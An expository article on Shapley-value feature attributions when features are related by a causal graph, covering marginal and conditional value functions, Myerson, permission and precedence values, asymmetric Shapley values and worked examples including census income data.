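# Shapley values for features related by a directed acyclic graph

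## Shapley values, dependent features and causal graphs

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a sum that several players earned together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s as part of cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve together and how their members might share the result. Machine learning researchers later adopted the rule to explain predictions. They treat a model's input features (such as age, income and blood pressure) as the players and the model's output as the sum to divide. Each feature receives a number that measures how far it moved a given prediction up or down from the average prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed this use in 2010, and it spread after a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee, according to *shapr* (2025), a paper by Jullum, Olsen and colleagues about the software package of the same name.

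Features in real data usually depend on each other, often because one causes another. For instance, age affects education, and education affects income. When a model uses education but not age, people can reasonably disagree about whether age deserves part of the credit. Shapley's formula does not settle this, because it starts from a game, and a model can be turned into a game in several ways.

### Players, coalitions and orders

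A game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to each coalition S. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit v(S) depends on which employees S come to work that day. A player is whatever receives credit. In explanations of predictions, this is usually a feature, but it can also be, for example, a causal link between two features.

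Player i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when i joins. It depends on who is already in S. Suppose players 1 and 2 each own a right-hand glove, player 3 owns a left-hand glove, and a pair sells for 1. Player 1 adds 1 to the coalition {3} and nothing to any other coalition.

Shapley's solution is to average over every order in which the players could arrive. Write P for the set of players who come before i in a given order. Then

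φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ].

Three glove owners can arrive in six orders. Player 1 completes a pair in only one of them (3, 1, 2), and so does player 2 (3, 2, 1), so each receives 1/6. Player 3 completes a pair in the four orders where they don't arrive first, and receives 2/3. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

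Many orders put the same players ahead of i, so the sum has a shorter form. If S is the set ahead of i, its members can arrive in |S|! different sequences, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Grouping the orders by S gives

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) gives both forms of the weight and equates them. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) write the weight as 1 divided by n times the number of coalitions of size |S| that leave out i. This form makes it easier to see that every coalition size gets the same total weight, 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With ten features, the step from knowing nothing to knowing feature i has weight 1/10, as much as all 126 steps that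 start from four known features combined. What a feature adds on its own therefore matters a lot, as does what it adds once all the others are known.

### The four axioms

The usual argument for this average is that it is the only rule with four properties. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) states them as follows and explains what each means for a model.

- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to v(N) − v(∅). For a model, the features together account for the whole gap between this prediction and the average one.
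- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two games, each player's value is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the two games. The explanation of an ensemble that averages several models is then the average of their explanations.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives 0.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same value.

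Shapley himself listed three axioms. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, the efficiency axiom requires the members of any coalition T that satisfies v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S to share exactly v(T). Adding a player from outside T gives a coalition that meets the same condition and has the same value, so that player must get 0. This form of efficiency therefore implies the null player property.

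Along any single order, the value after one player arrives is the value before the next one does, so the contributions telescope to v(N) − v(∅). Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Shapley Values* that efficiency therefore holds under any weights on the orders that sum to 1. Linearity and the null player property also hold. The symmetry axiom requires even-handed treatment of the orders, and Frye and colleagues drop it so that causes can enter before their effects.

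### Leaving a feature out

A trained model is a function f that takes a complete list of feature values and returns a number. Most models can't take an input with a feature such as blood pressure missing, so to define the game's value v(S), we have to choose what the model receives in place of the features outside S. The features in S keep the values x that the person or object actually has.

The simplest way to handle absent features is to replace each with a fixed value, called a baseline, but this is rather arbitrary. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, and an all-zero baseline. If male is coded as 0, a man's gender receives no credit. If male is coded as 1, and the model is adjusted to keep its predictions the same, his gender receives a credit of −10. For this reason, most methods average over a distribution of values instead.

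The marginal value function draws the absent features from their overall distribution and ignores the present ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

Here x_S stands for the observed values of the features in S, and X_rest for random values of all the others. In practice, one takes a sample of rows from the training data, overwrites the columns in S with the observed values, runs the model on each row and averages the outputs. The conditional value function draws the absent features from their distribution given the present ones:

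v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The conditional value function averages only over rows of data that agree with the observed values in S. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists the conditional and marginal versions among the common choices, along with the causal value function, which sets the present features by intervention in a causal graph. Some software calls the marginal version "interventional", which is confusing. Chen and colleagues trace the name to interventions on the input numbers rather than on the person or object they describe, and they prefer "marginal".

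All of these averaging rules give the same v(∅), the average prediction, and the same v(N), the actual prediction. By efficiency, the Shapley values therefore sum to v(N) − v(∅) under every rule, and the choice of rule affects only how this total is divided among the features. If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional values are equal for every coalition.

When features are dependent, the marginal and conditional rules give different values, and each rule has a characteristic fault. The marginal rule produces combinations of feature values that cannot occur. Frye and colleagues give an example from census data in which the present feature is "never married" and the random draw for the absent feature "relationship" is "husband". Jullum and colleagues object that the training data contained nothing like such points, so the model's output there has little practical meaning.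 That seems right for flexible models, whose output can be almost arbitrary far from their training data. The marginal rule is still very widely used because it needs no model of how the features depend on each other. According to Jullum and colleagues, almost all the popular packages compute only marginal values. Lundberg and Lee defined their method with conditional expectations, but the estimation procedure they suggested computes marginal ones.

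The conditional rule avoids impossible combinations of feature values, but it can give credit to features the model doesn't use. Janzing and colleagues give an example with two features that always match and take the values 0 and 1 with equal probability. The model returns the first feature, so f = X1. When both features are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide. Under the conditional rule, X2 = 1 implies X1 = 1, so v({X2}) = v({X1}) = 1 and each feature gets 1/4. Under the marginal rule, knowing X2 doesn't change the expected prediction, so v({X2}) stays at 1/2 and X1 gets the full 1/2.

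The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. The fitting method kept three features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement) and gave the other seven a coefficient of zero. Conditional Shapley values still assigned credit to all seven. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a fairness auditor might see credit on a feature that the designers deliberately excluded and wrongly conclude that the model depends on it. But Chen and colleagues note that the same behaviour helps an auditor who suspects a model of relying on a protected attribute through its correlates. They recommend marginal values for describing the function that the model computes, and conditional values for describing which features carry information about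 its output.

Conditional Shapley values are also unreliable when data are sparse. In Chen and colleagues' example, few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, so conditioning on that height leaves almost no rows to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case, where no other row shares any of a person's feature values, so conditioning on a single feature leaves only that person's row. The first feature in each ordering then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orderings gives every feature the same value, whatever the model does. Smoothing helps by counting nearby values as matches, but the result then depends on how close a value must be to count.

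The conditional rule satisfies the null player axiom even though a feature that the model ignores can receive credit, because the axiom concerns the game v and not the model f. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, X2 is not a null player, because adding it to the empty coalition raises the conditional value from 1/2 to 1. The distinction between game and model also matters for symmetry. Let f = X1 + X2, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. Suppose X1 equals 2 with probability p and X2 equals 2 with probability q. When both are 2, X1 receives 1 − p and X2 receives 1 − q. These differ whenever p and q do, although the model treats the two features identically. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it sensible, since the value further from its own average does more to explain why the output is unusual. Their reading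 seems better for an explanation that compares a prediction with the average.

The uniqueness theorem fixes the split once somebody has chosen v, so Sundararajan and Najmi go a little too far when they conclude that the many possible value functions make the theorem meaningless for explaining models. But the theorem doesn't determine which v to choose. Researchers still disagree about which choice is right, and part of the disagreement is about causes.

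### Causal graphs and interventions

A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a set of points with arrows between them, arranged so that no path along the arrows ever returns to its start. In a causal DAG the points are variables, and an arrow from A to B marks A as a direct cause of B. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, stress the meaning of a missing arrow: it asserts that there is no direct effect. The parents of a variable are those with an arrow straight into it. Its ancestors are all the variables from which a path of forward arrows leads to it. (Wang and colleagues also count a variable as its own ancestor; most of the Shapley literature has no use for that convention.)

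An order of the variables is admissible if every ancestor comes before its descendants. Every DAG has at least one such order. The chain A → B → C has exactly one. If A and B both cause C and are otherwise unconnected, there are two, because A and B can swap places.

The graph records which variables matter to which, and structural equations add how. Each variable gets an equation that computes it from its parents and a noise term:

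Xⱼ = fⱼ(parents of Xⱼ, Uⱼ).

The noise term Uⱼ stands for everything about Xⱼ that its parents do not determine. In the standard set-up, which Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, lays out, the noise terms are independent of each other, and no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones. One can then generate data by working through the variables in any admissible order, and the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

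p(x) = Π over all j of p(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ).

An intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(Xⱼ = a), deletes the equation for Xⱼ and puts the constant a in its place. All the other equations stay as they were. This last part is an assumption, and Wang and colleagues warn that it can fail in practice, for example when giving patients a treatment also changes how they report their symptoms. If the assumption holds, the distribution after setting a whole group S of variables is the old product without the factors for S:

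p(x_rest | do(X_S = x_S)) = Π over j outside S of p(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ),

where any parent that belongs to S takes the value to which the intervention set it. Wang and colleagues trace this formula to Robins in 1986, who called it the g-formula; other researchers found it again later and named it the manipulation theorem or the truncation formula. The missing factors are what separates doing from seeing. Observing a variable changes what one should believe about its causes. Setting the variable leaves its causes as they were, because the equation that linked them is gone.

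Data alone often cannot identify the graph. Ni gives an example with three variables in the chain X → Y → W, linear equations and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Reversing both arrows can produce exactly the same joint distribution, and so can a graph in which Y causes both X and W, but setting X changes W only in the original chain. A larger sample would only make the estimate of that shared distribution more precise. Choosing among the graphs requires further assumptions, such as non-Gaussian noise, or an experiment.

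### A chain of two features

A single small example is enough to show how much depends on these choices. X1 causes X2 through the equation

X2 = 0.5·X1 + U,

where X1 and U are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is f = 2·X2, so it never reads X1. The observed values are x1 = 2 and x2 = 3. Of the 3, the equation attributes 0.5 · 2 = 1 to X1, and the noise term must have been 2. The output is 6. The average output is 0, because X2 has mean 0, which leaves 6 to divide between the two features. Heskes and colleagues use a model of this form and suggest reading X1 as the season and X2 as the temperature, with bike rentals as the prediction.

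Two features make four coalitions. The model's output depends only on X2, so the value is 6 for both coalitions that contain X2. The value of the empty coalition is 0. The two rules give different values only for the coalition that contains X1 alone. The marginal rule draws X2 from its overall distribution, which has mean 0, so the expected output is 0. The conditional rule draws X2 from its distribution given X1 = 2, which has mean 1, so the expected output is 2.

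| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2 | 6 | 6 |
| X1 and X2 | 6 | 6 |

There are also just two orders, and the Shapley value is the plain average of the contributions in each.

| Order | Marginal credit (X1, X2) | Conditional credit (X1, X2) |
|---|---|---|
| X1, then X2 | 0, 6 | 2, 4 |
| X2, then X1 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Average | 0, 6 | 1, 5 |

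So the marginal Shapley values are 0 for X1 and 6 for X2, and the conditional ones are 1 and 5. Heskes and colleagues show more generally that if the model is β·X2 and the expected value of X2 given x1 is α·x1, then the conditional Shapley value of X1 is half of α·β·x1, and X2 gets the rest. In this example, α·β·x1 is 2.

Neither calculation used the direction of the arrow. Suppose that X1 and U are Gaussian, and compare a model with the arrow reversed, in which X2 is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.25, and X1 = 0.4·X2 + V, where V is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 0.8. The joint distribution of X1 and X2 is the same as before, so the marginal values are still 0 and 6, and the conditional values are still 1 and 5. But an intervention that sets X1 to 2 now leaves the mean of X2 at 0, whereas in the original chain it raises that mean to 1. The conditional value of X1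 is 1 even in the reversed model, where X1 has no influence on the prediction, and its marginal value is 0 even in the original chain, where it influences the prediction through X2. Heskes and colleagues make the same comparison across four causal structures, including one with a hidden common cause and one with mutual influence, and find that the marginal values are the same in all four, as are the ordinary conditional values.

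The direction of the arrows affects the Shapley values only if the calculation uses the graph, which it can do in three ways. One can change the orders in which features are added, by excluding those that put an effect before its cause or by giving some orders more weight than others. One can change the value function, by drawing the absent features from their distribution after an intervention on the present ones. Or one can change the players, by giving credit to the graph's arrows or noise terms instead of the features.

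## Games in which a graph limits cooperation

Game theorists combined Shapley values with graphs decades before anyone used Shapley values to explain a model's predictions. They used the graphs to describe which groups of people can cooperate. Myerson studied groups whose members must be able to communicate in 1977. In the early 1990s, Gilles, Owen and van den Brink studied groups whose members need a superior's permission, and Faigle and Kern studied groups in which some members must act before others in 1992.

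A game with three players, a, b and c, is enough to tell the resulting rules apart. It is a unanimity game, in which a group of players earns 1 if it includes every member of a given set, here {b, c}, and 0 otherwise. Player a therefore never adds anything. The graph has a single arrow, from a to b.

| Rule | What the link between a and b does | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | nothing | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
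| Myerson value | lets a and b cooperate, but not with c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conjunctive permission value | gives a a veto over b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Precedence Shapley value | makes b arrive after a | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

### Only connected groups cooperate

Myerson's graph is undirected, and an edge means that two players can communicate. He set out the idea in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games*. A coalition is connected if its members can all reach each other along edges without leaving the coalition. Any other coalition falls apart into connected components, and as the review *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) explains, it can't achieve its full worth because its members can't all communicate. It earns only what its components earn separately:

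v_G(S) = Σ over connected components R of S of v(R).

The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this restricted game v_G. If an edge joins every pair of players, every coalition is connected and the Myerson value equals the Shapley value of the original game.

The formula assumes that the value of the empty coalition, v(∅), is 0. For a model, v(∅) is the average prediction, so one has to subtract it first, or the sum will count it once per component. *Agents that Matter* (2026), which uses the Myerson value to divide credit among AI agents that communicate with each other, writes the restricted game in a form that also works when v(∅) is not 0.

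In the three-player game, the only edge joins a and b, so the full group {a, b, c} splits into {a, b} and {c}. Neither part contains both b and c, so the full group earns 0, as does every smaller coalition, and each player gets 0. If we add an edge between b and c, those two can cooperate directly and the values return to (0, 1/2, 1/2). If we instead add an edge between a and c, b and c can communicate only through a. All three must then be present to earn anything, so each gets 1/3, including a, which contributes only by connecting b and c.

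*GStarX* (2022) notes that the Myerson value is the only allocation rule that satisfies two axioms, component efficiency and fairness. Component efficiency requires the members of each component of the graph to share exactly what that component earns. Fairness requires that removing an edge change the payoffs of the two players it joined by the same amount. Myerson later extended the result to meetings of more than two players in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*. Fairness there means that a meeting benefits all its members equally.

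These two requirements are enough to determine every payoff, as the path a–b–c illustrates. We write ψ for the payoffs on this path.

- Suppose we cut the edge between a and b. Then b and c still have each other, and fairness makes them split the 1 equally, because both would get 0 without their edge. The payoffs are (0, 1/2, 1/2).
- Suppose we cut the edge between b and c instead. Then everyone gets 0, as in the table.
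- Fairness for the edge between a and b now requires ψ_a − 0 = ψ_b − 1/2. Fairness for the edge between b and c requires ψ_b − 0 = ψ_c − 0.
- Component efficiency requires the three payoffs to add up to 1. The only solution is (0, 1/2, 1/2).

The same argument works on any graph if one starts with no edges and adds them one at a time. Fairness determines the differences between neighbours' payoffs, and component efficiency determines the total payoff in each component.

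### Some players need permission

*Games with Permission Structures* (Gilles, Owen and van den Brink, 1991) begins with an example of a sale. A seller values an object at 10 dollars, one buyer values it at 20 and another at 30. A coalition that includes the seller is worth the highest valuation among its members, and a coalition without the seller is worth nothing. The Shapley values are about 21.67 for the seller, 1.67 for the first buyer and 6.67 for the second. If the seller may use the object but the first buyer holds the property rights, no sale can happen without the first buyer's consent. The seller and the first buyer then get 13.33 each, and the second buyer gets 3.33. The first buyer's share is eight times as large as before, although the valuations are the same.

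In general, an arrow from one player to another gives the first a veto over the second. A player's superiors are the player's ancestors in the graph. A coalition is feasible if it contains all the superiors of each of its members. Any coalition S has a largest feasible part, σ(S), which Gilles and colleagues obtain by removing every player who has a superior outside S. The restricted game pays each coalition what this part could earn in the original game:

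r(S) = v(σ(S)).

The conjunctive permission value is the Shapley value of r. "Conjunctive" means that a player needs the consent of all the players with an arrow to it. In the disjunctive version, the consent of one of them is enough.

In the three-player game, b can't act without a, so the feasible part of {b, c} is {c}, which earns 0. Only the full group earns 1. Since earning 1 requires all three players, each gets 1/3. Gilles and colleagues prove that for any unanimity game that requires the set T, the restricted version requires T and all the superiors of its members. The superiors then get the same share as the members of T.

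These shares add up quickly in a larger hierarchy. In one of their examples, player 1 is the superior of five others, some of whom also have other superiors. Each of the six players earns 1 alone and working together adds nothing, so the Shapley value gives each player 1. The permission value splits each player's 1 equally among that player and all their superiors, so player 1 gets 35/12, or almost 3, and player 6, who has three superiors, keeps 1/4.

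Van den Brink and Gilles (1996), in *Axiomatizations of the Conjunctive Permission Value for Games with Permission Structures*, supplied the axioms. Algaba and van den Brink (2019), in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, state them as efficiency, linearity and three more:

- Inessential player property: a player gets 0 if neither that player nor any of the player's subordinates ever adds anything.
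- Necessary player property: if nobody can earn anything without a certain player, that player gets at least as much as anyone else.
- Structural monotonicity: a player gets at least as much as each direct subordinate.

The last two axioms apply only to monotone games, in which an extra player never lowers a coalition's worth. In the three-player game, these axioms fully determine the payoffs. Players b and c are both necessary, so they get equal amounts, and a gets no more than they do. But a is b's superior, so a gets no less than b. All three payoffs are therefore equal, and by efficiency each is 1/3.

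Player *a* would have received nothing under Shapley's null player axiom, because *a* adds nothing to any coalition in the original game. The inessential player property is weaker and doesn't apply to *a*, because *a* has a productive subordinate.

### Some players must arrive first

Faigle and Kern take an arrow from a to b to mean that b can arrive only after a. (Their own arrows run from the later player to the earlier one. They are reversed here to match the arrows of a causal graph.) As with permission, the feasible coalitions are those that contain all the ancestors of each of their members. Gilles and colleagues assign the other coalitions a reduced worth, but Faigle and Kern leave them out of the game, so v doesn't have to be defined for them.

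Shapley's average over all orders becomes an average over the admissible ones. With P again standing for the players ahead of i, the precedence Shapley value is

Hᵢ = (1 / number of admissible orders) · Σ over admissible orders of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ].

If there are no arrows, every order is admissible and H is the ordinary Shapley value.

Of the six orders of a, b and c, three put a before b:

| Admissible order | Who completes the pair {b, c} |
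|---|---|
| a, b, c | c |
| a, c, b | b |
| c, a, b | b |

So b gets 2/3, c gets 1/3 and a gets nothing. Without the arrow, b and c would each complete the pair in three of the six orders. The arrow rules out two orders in which c completes it (b, a, c and b, c, a) but only one in which b does (c, b, a). Because b must come after a, it is more likely to come after c as well, and whichever of b and c comes later gets the 1.

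The permission and precedence values differ greatly here even though they allow the same coalitions and assign the same earnings to each, 1 for the full group and 0 for the rest. The permission value divides the 1 equally because every player was needed, while the precedence value gives it all to whoever arrives last. Algaba and van den Brink make this difference explicit with a second set of axioms for the permission value, one of which requires equal payoffs whenever the game needs all the players.

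The corresponding axiom for Faigle and Kern's value uses what they call hierarchical strength. For a feasible coalition S and a player i in S,

hᵢ(S) = (number of admissible orders in which i comes after the rest of S) / (number of admissible orders).

The orders here include all the players, not only those in S. One member of S always comes last, so the strengths within S add up to 1. For S = {a, b, c}, they are 0 for a, 2/3 for b and 1/3 for c. The axiom requires that in the unanimity game on S, the members of S get payoffs in proportion to their strengths. Together with efficiency, linearity and the null player property, it determines the value uniquely. (A null player is now one who adds nothing in any admissible order.)

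To see why, note that every game on the feasible coalitions is a weighted sum of unanimity games, one for each nonempty feasible coalition T. The weight Δ(T), which game theorists call T's dividend, is what T earns beyond the dividends of all the smaller feasible coalitions inside it:

Δ(T) = v(T) − Σ over nonempty feasible coalitions R strictly inside T of Δ(R).

The axioms settle how to divide each unanimity game, and linearity adds up the results:

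Hᵢ = Σ over feasible T that contain i of hᵢ(T) · Δ(T).

With no arrows, each member of T is equally likely to come last, so the members split T's dividend equally. This equal split gives the ordinary Shapley value.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, separate the effect of the arrows from the effect of counting every admissible order equally. They keep efficiency, linearity and the null player property, and add monotonicity, meaning that nobody gets a negative payoff in a monotone game. They replace hierarchical strength with maximal support, which says that in the unanimity game on a feasible coalition, a player with a descendant in that coalition gets nothing. These five axioms allow any average over admissible orders, whatever their probabilities. In the three-player game, they force a's payoff to be 0, but c could get anything from 0 to 1, depending on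 the probability of the order a, b, c. The 2/3 and 1/3 come from giving all three orders the same probability, which the axioms don't require.

When all admissible orders are equally probable, players who contribute nothing can change how the others split their earnings. Suppose players 1 and 2 together earn 1, and player 1 is at the head of a chain of further players who contribute nothing. With m players in all, player 2 can arrive at any of m points relative to the chain. Player 1 completes the pair only if player 2 arrives before the whole chain, so player 1 gets 1/m and player 2 gets (m − 1)/m. With ten players, the eight who contribute nothing change the split from 1/2 each to 1/10 and 9/10. Algaba and van den Brink consider this undesirable, and it looks hard to defend. They describe an alternative called the hierarchical solution, which divides each dividend Δ(T) using only the admissible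 orders of T's own members. The other eight players then have no effect, and players 1 and 2 get 1/2 each. In the game with a, b and c, both methods give the same result, because the only nonzero dividend belongs to the full group.

Forré and Jansma (2025), in *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions*, replace hierarchical strength with a different notion of symmetry, which leads them to share out a coalition's dividend by counting paths through a graph of coalitions. Their rule gives the original Shapley values when there are no restrictions, but it differs from Faigle and Kern's even in simple examples with restrictions. So there is more than one reasonable way to treat the players symmetrically apart from the graph.

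### Which restriction fits causes and effects

Myerson's restriction is a poor match for a causal graph. It ignores the direction of the arrows and, more seriously, prevents features with no causal connection from cooperating, even though a model can combine them. For instance, a model might multiply a patient's age by the dose of a drug that doctors assigned at random. Myerson's rule would replace the joint effect of age and dose with the sum of their separate effects, just as it removed the 1 when c had no edge to b. The credits would then no longer add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

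Connectivity makes much more sense when the model's input is a graph. A graph neural network might take a molecule, with atoms as points and bonds as edges, and compute its output by repeatedly passing information between neighbours. The atoms are then the players, and the edges have no direction. Deleting atoms at random often leaves disconnected fragments unlike anything the network saw in training, and Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, worry that the network's outputs on these fragments bias the credit given to each atom. Myerson's restricted game needs the network's output only on connected pieces. This also reduces computation when there are few edges, since a chain of 20 atoms has 210 connected pieces but over a million subsets. However, it assumes that disconnected groups have additive effects on the output,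 as *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) explains. Bui and colleagues report up to 27.55% better explanation accuracy than the best competing method, but their explainer also scores pairs of atoms and searches for important groups, so the improvement can't all be attributed to connectivity. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, treat the choice between Shapley and Myerson values as a modelling decision, which seems right.

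Permission structures respect the direction of the arrows, but a feature can contribute to a prediction even when its cause is unknown. If a model uses only today's temperature, we can compute its prediction from the temperature, whether or not we also know the season. In the earlier chain example, X1 causes X2, the model uses only X2, and the prediction is 6 above average. Under the conditional value function, knowing X2 alone is worth 6. The permission rule reduces this to 0 because X1 is absent, and then credits X1 with the full 6 when it arrives second. Averaged over the two orders, X1 gets 4 and X2 gets 2. With the marginal value function they get 3 each, so half the credit goes to X1, even though the model doesn't use it and its value makes no difference under that function.

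Precedence constraints fit better because they use the direction of the arrows and let causally unrelated features cooperate, and the credits still add up to the whole gap. In the chain example they leave only the order X1, then X2, so X1 gets credit for what its value reveals about the prediction before we know X2 (2 under the conditional value function, 0 under the marginal one), and X2 gets the rest. Frye and colleagues use this restriction for features. It is a convention about explanation, since we can learn an effect before its cause. It also gives no credit to causes that matter only in combination with their effects. If the three-player game required a as well as b and c, the precedence value would still be (0, 2/3, 1/3), because a always arrives before b and so never completes the group.

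## Asymmetric Shapley values: causes enter before effects

Frye and colleagues let the user decide how much each order counts. Their asymmetric Shapley value uses the same marginal contributions as the ordinary one, but replaces the equal weight 1/n! with a chosen weight w(π) for each order π:

φᵢ = Σ over all orders π of w(π) · [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ].

P is again the set of features ahead of i. The weights are at least 0 and sum to 1, and v is the conditional value function. If all admissible orders get equal weight and all other orders get 0, the result is Faigle and Kern's precedence value, applied to the features of a model.

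Frye and colleagues use the conditional value function because, they argue, an explanation has to get the correlations right before it can use causal knowledge. The chain example shows the problem with the marginal value function, which gives 0 to X1 and 6 to X2 in both orders, so reweighting the orders changes nothing. With this function, the same is true of any model that adds up separate functions of its features, because each feature then contributes the same amount whichever features are already present. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cancer prognosis, describes this as a general property of marginal values. It holds for the paper's linear example but not for models in which features interact.

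### The case against symmetry

The symmetry axiom requires equal credit for two features that are interchangeable in the game. According to Frye and colleagues, two features are interchangeable under the conditional value function if learning either one leads to the same expected prediction, whatever else we know about the person. This can happen because the model's output has nothing to do with either feature, in which case the null player axiom already gives both of them 0. More commonly, each feature determines the other, so knowing one amounts to knowing both.

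Suppose one of the two features is a cause that completely determines the other. We might then want to give the cause all the credit, since its effect adds no information, but symmetry requires an equal split.

The earlier example from Janzing and colleagues, with two features that always match, shows what dropping the symmetry axiom does. The model returns X1, and the ordinary conditional values are 1/4 each. Asymmetric values instead give 1/2 to the cause, which enters first, and nothing to the effect. If X2 causes X1, X1 therefore gets nothing even though it is the only feature the model uses. This makes asymmetric values unsuitable for finding out what the model computes.

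The argument shows that an unequal split can be reasonable, but not that causes should always come first. Frye and colleagues don't claim that they should, and also propose a version in which effects come first.

Frye and colleagues add that asymmetric Shapley values are the only ones with the three remaining properties (efficiency, linearity and null player), citing earlier work in game theory on "random-order values" and "quasivalues". This claim also requires monotonicity, which Lee and colleagues include in their list of axioms. For example, with two players, weights of 2 and −1 on the two orders satisfy all three properties, but in a game whose value is 1 when both players are present and 0 otherwise, they give one player 2 and the other −1. With monotonicity added, the axioms rule out negative weights but allow any probability distribution over the orders.

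### Distal and proximate orders

Frye and colleagues propose two ways to set the weights using causal knowledge. The distal choice gives equal weight to all orders in which every known ancestor comes before its descendants, and no weight to the rest. It favours explanations in terms of root causes. The proximate choice puts descendants before their ancestors and favours immediate causes.

In the chain example, where the model is f = 2·X2, the choice of orders gives these credits:

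| Choice of orders | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distal: X1 first | 2 | 4 |
| Ordinary: both orders equally | 1 | 5 |
| Proximate: X2 first | 0 | 6 |

Intermediate weights give intermediate results. If the order with X1 first has weight w, then X1 gets 2w and X2 gets 6 − 2w.

If X1 is the season, X2 the temperature and the prediction a number of bike rentals, the distal calculation starts with the season. Knowing the season, we expect a temperature of 1, which adds 2 to the prediction. The actual temperature is 3, and the extra 2 degrees add 4. In the proximate calculation, we already know the temperature when we learn the season, so the season adds nothing. Unlike the marginal and ordinary conditional values, the distal values depend on the direction of the arrow. If X2 caused X1, X2 would enter first, and the distal values would be 0 for X1 and 6 for X2.

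The proximate values match the marginal ones here only because the model ignores X1. Suppose X1 and U are Gaussian and the model is instead f = X1 + 2·X2, so the prediction is 8 above average.

| Choice | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distal | 4 | 4 |
| Proximate | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Marginal | 2 | 6 |

When X2 enters first, its value of 3 raises the expected value of X1 from 0 to 1.2, and X2 gets credit for that 1.2. The proximate choice therefore credits an effect for the information it provides about its cause, so "explanation by immediate causes" is an odd description of it. The proximate choice makes more sense as a measure of what the cause adds once we know its effects.

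The distal credit of 4 for X1 consists of 2 that the model takes directly from X1 and 2 that reaches the model through X2. Van de Wiel and colleagues derive the general formula for a linear model. If the effect is γ times the cause plus noise, and the model is β₁ · cause + β₂ · effect, with both features averaging 0, the distal values are

cause: (β₁ + β₂γ) · cause,

effect: β₂ · (effect − γ · cause).

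The cause's value equals the total effect in mediation analysis, a standard method for separating a cause's direct influence from its influence through an intermediate variable. Asymmetric Shapley values also apply to nonlinear models, but the proof that they match mediation analysis covers only this simple case.

Users don't need a complete graph. If they know only that age comes before everything else, they can put age first and give all orders of the remaining features equal weight. The software of Jullum and colleagues accepts such partial knowledge as a sequence of groups and treats the features inside each group alike. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) proves that restricting the orders can make exact values easier to compute for some models and graphs.

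### Sex and income in census data

Frye and colleagues tested the distal choice on Census Income, a public dataset with twelve usable features about individual people. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units each to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The network got 84.7% of the test cases right, compared with about 76% for always guessing the more common class.

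To explain the network as a whole, they averaged the Shapley values for the probability it gave to each person's true class over many people. These averages add up to the difference between two accuracies. The first is the accuracy of drawing each person's answer at random from the network's predicted probabilities for that person. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is the accuracy of drawing the answer from the prediction for another, randomly chosen person. If the network's average prediction matches the class balance, this second accuracy is about 64% (0.76² + 0.24²).

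They used crude causal knowledge, requiring age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, which included marital status, education, occupation and working class. They imposed no order within either group. One in 495 orders meets this condition. They estimated the values from a million random samples, and used a second neural network to generate the absent features given the present ones.

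The marginal values suggested that the network relied more on marital status than on "relationship" (a person's role in the household). These two features are so closely correlated that their conditional values were equal. Sex had a fairly small value under the ordinary conditional rule but the largest under the distal one, where it accounted for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. Frye and colleagues explain that sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours well enough to be a strong predictor of income on its own.

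That explanation is plausible, but two things complicate the causal reading. First, some values of "relationship", such as "husband", specify a person's sex, so part of what the network learns from that feature is the person's sex. Second, sex enters before age in half of the admissible orders. If the men and women in the data differ in age, sex then gets credit for the information it provides about age, even though sex doesn't cause age.

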